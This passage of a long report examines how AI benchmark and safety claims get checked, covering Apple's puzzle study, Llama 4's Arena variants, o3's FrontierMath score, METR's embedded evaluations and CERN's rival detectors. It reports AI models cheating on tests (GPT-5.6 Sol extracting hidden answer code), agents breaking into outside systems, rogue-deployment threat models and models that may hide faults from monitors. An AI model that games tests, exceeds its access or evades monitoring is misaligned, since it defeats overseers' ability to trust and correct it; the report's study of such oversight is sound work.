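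The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, one pair can stay in the boat, taking another pair across on each trip and returning for the next. No actor is separated from their agent, and repeating this simple pattern moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. This supports Apple's later remark that such puzzles test planning poorly.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go too far in concluding that Apple's poor River Crossing results came from the unsolvable puzzles, because Apple's models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved. The replication tested Gemini and none of the models in Apple's study. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two, so at least part of the difference probably comes from using another model. Google's charitable arm funded part of the replication. The team says the funder had no role in the research,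 but a study of Google's own model would be more independent without that money.

### Reasoning models since 2025

Apple's suggestion that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier now looks less plausible. Apple measured the points at which certain models collapsed, but developers have since replaced those models several times. A month after Apple's paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires long proofs for unfamiliar problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) sets that result beside Apple's critique.

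These puzzles are also easy for a model that can write and run a program, as current models routinely do. Apple deliberately excluded such tools, comparing them to software in an exam that tests whether students can integrate by hand. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all four puzzles on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how many moves those models can write unaided before making a mistake.

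### Why the faults came to light in days

Apple's study drew its first published criticism within days, while DeepMind's faulty scaling formula stood for two years, partly because Apple's study was so easy to check. Apple had printed its prompts and rules in full, and anyone could buy access to the models. Chan could run the Tower of Hanoi test on Claude and read what it wrote without permission from Apple or Anthropic. DeepSeek had also released R1's weights, which let Apple run the model on its own computers and switch off the randomness in its output.

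Attention also helped researchers find the faults, because the paper had a provocative title and a conclusion that many people in the field wanted to refute. Few people volunteer to check a fitted constant in a long technical paper, and most evaluation studies are closer to that case.

Even here, researchers' access was incomplete. Apple published charts but not the exact success rates, so the Madrid team had to estimate them by eye. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so Apple analysed only the reasoning of Claude and DeepSeek's models. Once a company withdraws a model from sale, outsiders can rerun the test only if someone has released the weights.

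Outsiders could still make checks of this kind if a merged developer kept selling its models. If it kept its strongest models for internal use and published only results about them, a reader could still prove that six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but nobody outside could discover, as Chan did, that the model had stopped trying.

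## Outside checks of the benchmark scores claimed for Llama 4 and o3

Apple's critics could rerun its puzzles because they could buy access to the same models. Outsiders cannot reproduce a score if the developer has not released the version of the model that produced it. OpenAI reported such a score for o3 in December 2024, and Meta did the same for Llama 4 in April 2025. Each company quoted results on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built by another organisation. Those organisations got much lower results when they tested the released models.

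### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, lets anyone type a request and see answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Users decide what counts as better, so a pleasant answer can beat a correct one.

Counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that sports rankings also use. It gives every model a score, R, and finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. The chance that model A beats model B is

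1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. The method assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of how it performs.

### The Maverick that Meta tested and the one it released

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That score put it second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the newsletter article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

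People could not download the experimental version. LMArena, as the site's operators then called themselves, said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder reports that its answers were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Meta had also published the weights of the ordinary Maverick, so LMArena could test that too. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that it placed 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The correction took about a week.

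Meta had not quite lied. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score revealed little about the model they were getting. The Decoder quotes Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. LeCun was on bad terms with the company by then, but his account fits what LMArena had found nine months earlier.

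The 32nd place may make Maverick look worse than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many tests with checkable answers. The two lists include different models, so their ranks are only roughly comparable, but neither supports second place.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers at Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's own rules had encouraged this. They analysed two million contests involving 243 models. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025, and identified the makers of unnamed models from the models' descriptions of themselves. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including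 those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They traced 10 to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to academic laboratories.

A developer could test many variants privately and publish the score of only the one it chose to release. The site's operators first answered that they publish scores only for models that the public can use. Willison objected that this did not address the problem, since a company could still publish only its highest score.

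Singh and colleagues also found that the site's data went mostly to a few companies. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every request the model receives and can train on them. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% between them. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained one model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

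Arena disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also noted that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the real site, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on the site's requests. Arena's objection to ArenaHard is stronger than its others, and the experiment doesn't show how much such training would change a model's place on the public leaderboard.

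The dispute over data shares is mostly about which models count as open. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only the models the researchers classed as fully open source, based on their licences. Adding the 29.7% for other models with public weights gives 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

Cohere had a commercial interest in the result, and the paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models to the site. That interest also led to the study. In November 2024 these authors noticed that a Cohere model was appearing in fewer contests than its competitors and asked the operators why, which an academic who had never entered a model would have had little reason to do. They learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

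### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

If all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring variant would, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is. This is because the highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score, in points |
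|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so variants. Limiting each developer to three at a time, as Singh and colleagues suggested, would still leave a bias of about 8 points, so they also wanted the site to publish every score.

An error of 10 points is realistic. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can withdraw the lower score can use that noise to rank higher.

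Arena estimated that 50 private tests add about 11 points when each variant has 3,000 votes, half the figure in the table. The two estimates are compatible, because quadrupling a variant's votes halves its random error. Arena also said, correctly, that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release. If a model collects two new votes for every old one, an initial bias of 20 points falls to about 7. But most people read the launch announcement, which comes out before those votes arrive.

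Most of Maverick's fall must have come from the customising rather than from luck of this kind. The models ranked near Cohere's two copies were roughly 3 or 4 points apart. If models near the top were as close together, a fall of 30 places would be about 100 points, five times the bias from choosing among 27 equally good variants. Nobody outside Meta and the site knows how much the choice among variants added, because the other variants' scores are still private.

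Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. It marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and keeps a public list of retired models. Under these rules Arena would now catch what Meta did with Maverick, but a developer may still test several variants, pick the luckiest and keep the other scores private.

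### o3's 25% and 10% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, the group that corrected DeepMind's scaling formula, introduced it in November 2024. When OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models scored under 2% on FrontierMath and that o3, "in aggressive test-time compute settings", scored over 25%. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

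OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch published its own result two days later, on 18 April. Dataconomy puts that result at about 10%. The company's claim had stood for four months only because outsiders had no model to test.

Epoch had not taken part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap between their scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold (the software that runs a model's code and manages its attempts). It may also have used different problems, since an early version of the test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

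The choice of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45. If those 180 were all among Epoch's 290, it would still score 45 out of 290, or about 16%, if it failed all the others.

The best evidence came from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI had invited the foundation to test an early o3 in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the early version scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adjusted for chat and other products, and that customers could not buy the computing power behind the December scores. It also said that the early model's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset,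 which may have helped it on those puzzles.

At the high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles in ARC Prize's test before failing or running out of time, and got 82% of those right. The answers that came back first were also the most accurate, so the 37 were probably the easier ones, and ARC Prize left the 82% off its leaderboard for that reason. If unanswered puzzles were counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

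OpenAI's original claim was probably true of the system it tested. Chen had mentioned the computing power used, and Epoch noted that OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's 10%. But the 25% score got most of the attention, and a news report reprinted by BusinessGhana describes it as probably an upper bound. The lower score would have been much more useful to a customer who bought o3 in April.

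### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch had a financial tie to the company whose score it was checking. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back so that it could test models on answers no developer had seen. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying.

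Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore run the test privately whenever it liked. It could also have trained on the problems, although there is no evidence that it did. Epoch needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else, so other organisations could not easily check Epoch's work either.

The contract did leave Epoch free to test any model and publish the result, and Epoch published a score less than half the one claimed by OpenAI, its funder. A checker that depends on a company's money can still publicly contradict that company if the contract protects publication. Epoch's silence before December 2024 is less reassuring, because the same contract let OpenAI decide when the funding became public.

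Separate testers could not protect against mistakes in the problems themselves. Early on, mathematicians rechecked a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

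A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so OpenAI's score and Epoch's were probably both too low. Comparing the two scores could not have exposed this shared error, which lasted 19 months. It was discovered when models were good enough at mathematics for their solutions to cast doubt on the official answers.

### Benchmark checking in 2026

Journalists are now warier of the scores developers publish at launch. When Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it seemed to make Meta competitive again, provided that independent experts could confirm the results. The article also mentioned the earlier manipulation.

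Besides having to watch for models that cheat, independent testers have become clearer about what a bare score leaves out. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list the gaps in most announcements of AI successes in mathematics, including undisclosed failures, unknown costs and unknown help from people. Counting successes without knowing the number of attempts is the same mistake as publishing the best of 27 scores. They propose choosing the problems in advance and giving every model the same budget.

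A test from October 2026 shows how thorough outside checks can be. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems whose solutions were known to be at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and took points off for wrong answers to discourage guessing. First Proof published the solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the system logs.

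OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs the same model inside a more elaborate scaffold, solved nine for $1,888. Ten problems are too few to measure that advantage precisely. But Epoch had to guess at this kind of gap in 2025, when it could not see OpenAI's scaffold or what the December runs had cost.

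## Evaluators allowed inside the labs: METR and others

Epoch AI could only suggest reasons why its score for o3 was lower than OpenAI's, because it had tested the model from outside the company. Other evaluators have since had far better access. During 2026 the nonprofit METR tested internal models from four companies, read the reasoning that developers hide from customers, and moved six of its staff into Anthropic's offices. METR had no legal right to this access, which each company chose to grant, and each contract determined how much METR could tell the public.

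OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts the company was using in late 2025. Outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before they published. An unreleased model's answers, and any findings based on them, counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though it said some declined, and never made payment depend on the results. Outside review on these terms could still change OpenAI's testing. When reviewers including METR recommended changes to its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI adopted some of them and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

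Testers often got a finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research, which helped to build the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Claude in 2025, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Apollo's reasons are that companies use new models internally long before they sell them, and that the danger depends as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Its main example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before outside testers would have seen the model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but METR had made a similar case in January 2025.

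### Four companies' internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the full text that a reasoning model writes as it works. Each also told METR how its staff used AI, how it monitored that use, and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

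METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harm the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the attempt could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would hold up against strong security. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

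METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the disclosure of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and left after reading its private report, the public report would look the same, just as a leaderboard doesn't show the weaker variants a developer has withdrawn. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It challenged relatively few redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

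### The test that GPT-5.6 Sol broke

On 26 June 2026 METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used the model through an API and could see its raw reasoning. It also tested a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. It gives a model software tasks whose length it knows from how long skilled people take, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

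chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

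| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With k set to 1 for illustration, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would complete 22% of the tasks that take a person 40 hours, and a model with a 270-hour horizon would complete 87%. Discarding the attempts did not help much, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks, which largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

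METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but when METR's own test failed to give a robust result, it had to rely partly on the developer's figures, which an independent check is meant to avoid.

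METR was partly reassured because OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour inside the company and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR thought that more worrying tendencies would probably have come to light too. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, since such a model might have learned to hide them. METR therefore argues that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, because testing the finished model cannot show whether it has few faults or is hiding them.

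OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR reported an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

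### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little danger, beginning with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

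Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a longer argument about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude comes from the same company as the models in question and had much the same training, so its review is far from independent.

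In October, METR gave its assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

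A judgment that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be reassessed for every more capable model. If Anthropic had shown that its training reliably produces well-behaved models, that evidence might also have applied to the next model.

Sixteen days later METR published two more documents, based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D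 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, because it also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers without access to the private version would have come away with a calmer impression than the one inside the company.

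The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review but did neither. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the November assessment, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. As evaluators see more confidential information, their conclusions become better informed, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

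### Evaluators at desks inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the day the essay appeared. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and a workspace, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports.

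OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside those models).

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can see or do | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with company equipment and internal tools | Its own reports, with redactions that Anthropic can require |
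| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information and possible delays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
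| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and some internal tests | Its own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Critics said that OpenAI's version fell short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen its evaluators well. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations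 with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing."

Even Apollo, which can talk to staff, cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. That right is valuable because readers could learn something from a pattern of refusals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the freedom to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

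OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how detailed the terms can be. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although seeing such models is one of the main reasons for working inside a company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can act on a warning, but the public will not be able to tell whether the committee received one.

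Their financial arrangements with the labs also differ. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR has historically declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Goodfire looks less independent. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work. That may be useful to OpenAI's researchers without being much of a check on them.

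### The accord's auditors

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on advanced AI that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

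The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. None of the five commitments covers what an auditor may see or publish, so a company could meet the December deadline with a narrow engagement whose results stay private, or with something close to METR's arrangement at Anthropic. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessors as a way of keeping its promises under the accord. If the companies' planned standards body launches, it could narrow the range of arrangements by certifying auditors.

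### Whether such evaluators are independent

The case against METR is that it depends on the companies for almost everything it needs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where accountants would have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as the precedent for embedded evaluators, but banks, unlike AI companies, cannot ask their supervisors to leave.

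METR has said that neither the four-company report nor the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation amounted to robust accountability, and it publishes the terms it worked under. It does not depend on company fees, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has published unwelcome findings, including three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 that faulted the evidence or questioned whether the company had crossed a threshold.

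Those reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, but they don't show what would happen after a much harsher verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic in October and again in November that the risk was low, and none of its published conclusions in these cases required a company to stop using a model. Nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if one did. The right to announce that a company has withdrawn would help, because ending an awkward inquiry would then do some damage to the company's reputation. METR gave up that right in the four-company pilot.

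*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators rely mostly on judgement rather than on shared rules like those of financial accounting, so even an evaluator with no ties to the company could not offer the same assurance as a financial auditor. If she is right, redaction is a more serious problem than friendship between evaluators and lab staff, because researchers cannot develop shared methods from evidence they never see.

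Evaluators with divided loyalties can still expose errors. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not find the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have missed it if staff had not been preparing material for METR. Similarly, DeepMind's researchers traced the fault in their scaling formula only after Epoch AI raised a specific objection.

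METR has also found faults directly. Its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. In both cases, the testers found vulnerabilities that METR described as novel.

A government tester avoids some of METR's ties. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's own cybersecurity tests, separate from Anthropic's four incidents. Those four all occurred in tests built by one partner, whose set-up mistakenly gave the models internet access. An incident in a second organisation's tests makes it harder to blame a single faulty set-up.

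Access can also become less useful over time. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If that continues, evaluators will learn less from raw reasoning, which was one of the main things they gained access to in 2026.

### What an evaluator loses with only one developer

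In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan compared how often AI agents from different companies cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI business | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

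Small gaps in such a table mean little, since one bad scenario out of 25 could explain the whole difference between Claude and Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is far too large to come from one scenario. It also shows that heavy cheating is avoidable, which neither number could show alone. An evaluator that had measured only Grok might have concluded that a cheating rate of about half is normal for agents of this generation.

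METR's judgements about GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the same kind of comparison. METR called the model's cheating rate high because other companies' models had cheated less in the same tests, and it called the model's abilities unremarkable because they were not far beyond the state of the art. If there were only one developer, the state of the art would be that developer's previous model.

The public has comparisons of released models, but almost none of the more capable models that companies keep for their own use. METR saw the internal models of four companies in early 2026 but avoided inviting comparisons between them, partly to keep the companies willing to take part. Gray Swan compared companies openly, using models that customers can buy.

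If AI developers merged, evaluators could still learn something by comparing the merged company's models. The results for Google's two models in Gray Swan's tests, for example, differ almost eightfold. But a behaviour that came from the company's shared training methods would appear in all its models, and an evaluator could easily mistake it for a property of AI in general.

A merger might let evaluators publish more of their evidence. Anthropic justified its redactions in November by the risk of helping other developers, and that reason would weaken if no close competitors were left. Evaluators would gain nothing, however, if the merged project worked under military secrecy or feared foreign rivals as much as Anthropic fears domestic ones.

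Evaluators would also lose bargaining power. METR can work at OpenAI if Anthropic shuts it out, and a company that refuses access looks worse when its competitors have granted it. Altman promised employee-like access in response to Anthropic's promise, and critics could compare OpenAI's narrower programme with the one Anthropic had already started. A single developer could set whatever terms it liked, and an evaluator that refused them would have no frontier models left to examine from the inside.

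## ATLAS and CMS: two experiments at one particle collider

CERN, which some advocates of a merged AI project take as their model, has one giant collider but two rival teams that check each other's results. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, sends protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and collides them at several points. Two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, surround two of those points and record the particles that fly out. Each belongs to a separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists. Both teams study the same kind of collision, so each can check most of what the other finds.

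### Why CERN built two detectors

By the time CERN planned the LHC, two detectors per collider had become the norm. *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* (Grannis and Montgomery, 2023) lists the major colliders since about 1980, nearly all of which had at least two general-purpose experiments. Grannis and Montgomery both worked on D0, the second detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, which ran until 2011. They were also arguing for a second detector at a new collider, so they had a reason to pick cases where the second detector had proved useful.

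In 2011 the Tevatron's older experiment, CDF, reported a bump in its data that might have been a new particle with a mass of about 144 GeV (1 GeV is close to the mass of a proton). The bump was a little over 3 standard deviations, or 3 sigma, above the expected background. Chance alone produces an excess of 3 sigma about once in 740 tries. D0, the Tevatron's other experiment, followed the same analysis closely, saw no bump, and put the likelihood that the particle existed at less than 1 in 100,000.

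CDF also corrected D0, though D0 never found its mistake. In 2008 D0 reported a new particle, the Omega-b, with a mass of 6,165 MeV. A year later CDF found what seemed to be the same particle at 6,054 MeV, and a third experiment later got 6,046 MeV. After checking its newer data, D0 conceded that physicists should disregard its result.

Physicists inside a collaboration often doubt its results too, but Grannis and Montgomery point out that modern collaborations try to speak with one voice, which makes internal doubt less effective as a check. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, warn that a collaboration can fall into "group-think" after repeating the same arguments to itself. They add that competition pushes teams to make their analyses more sensitive and to publish sooner. After D0 published a rough measurement of how fast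 one type of particle turns into its antiparticle, CDF, which had the better equipment for it, soon published a more precise one.

### How the detectors and teams differ

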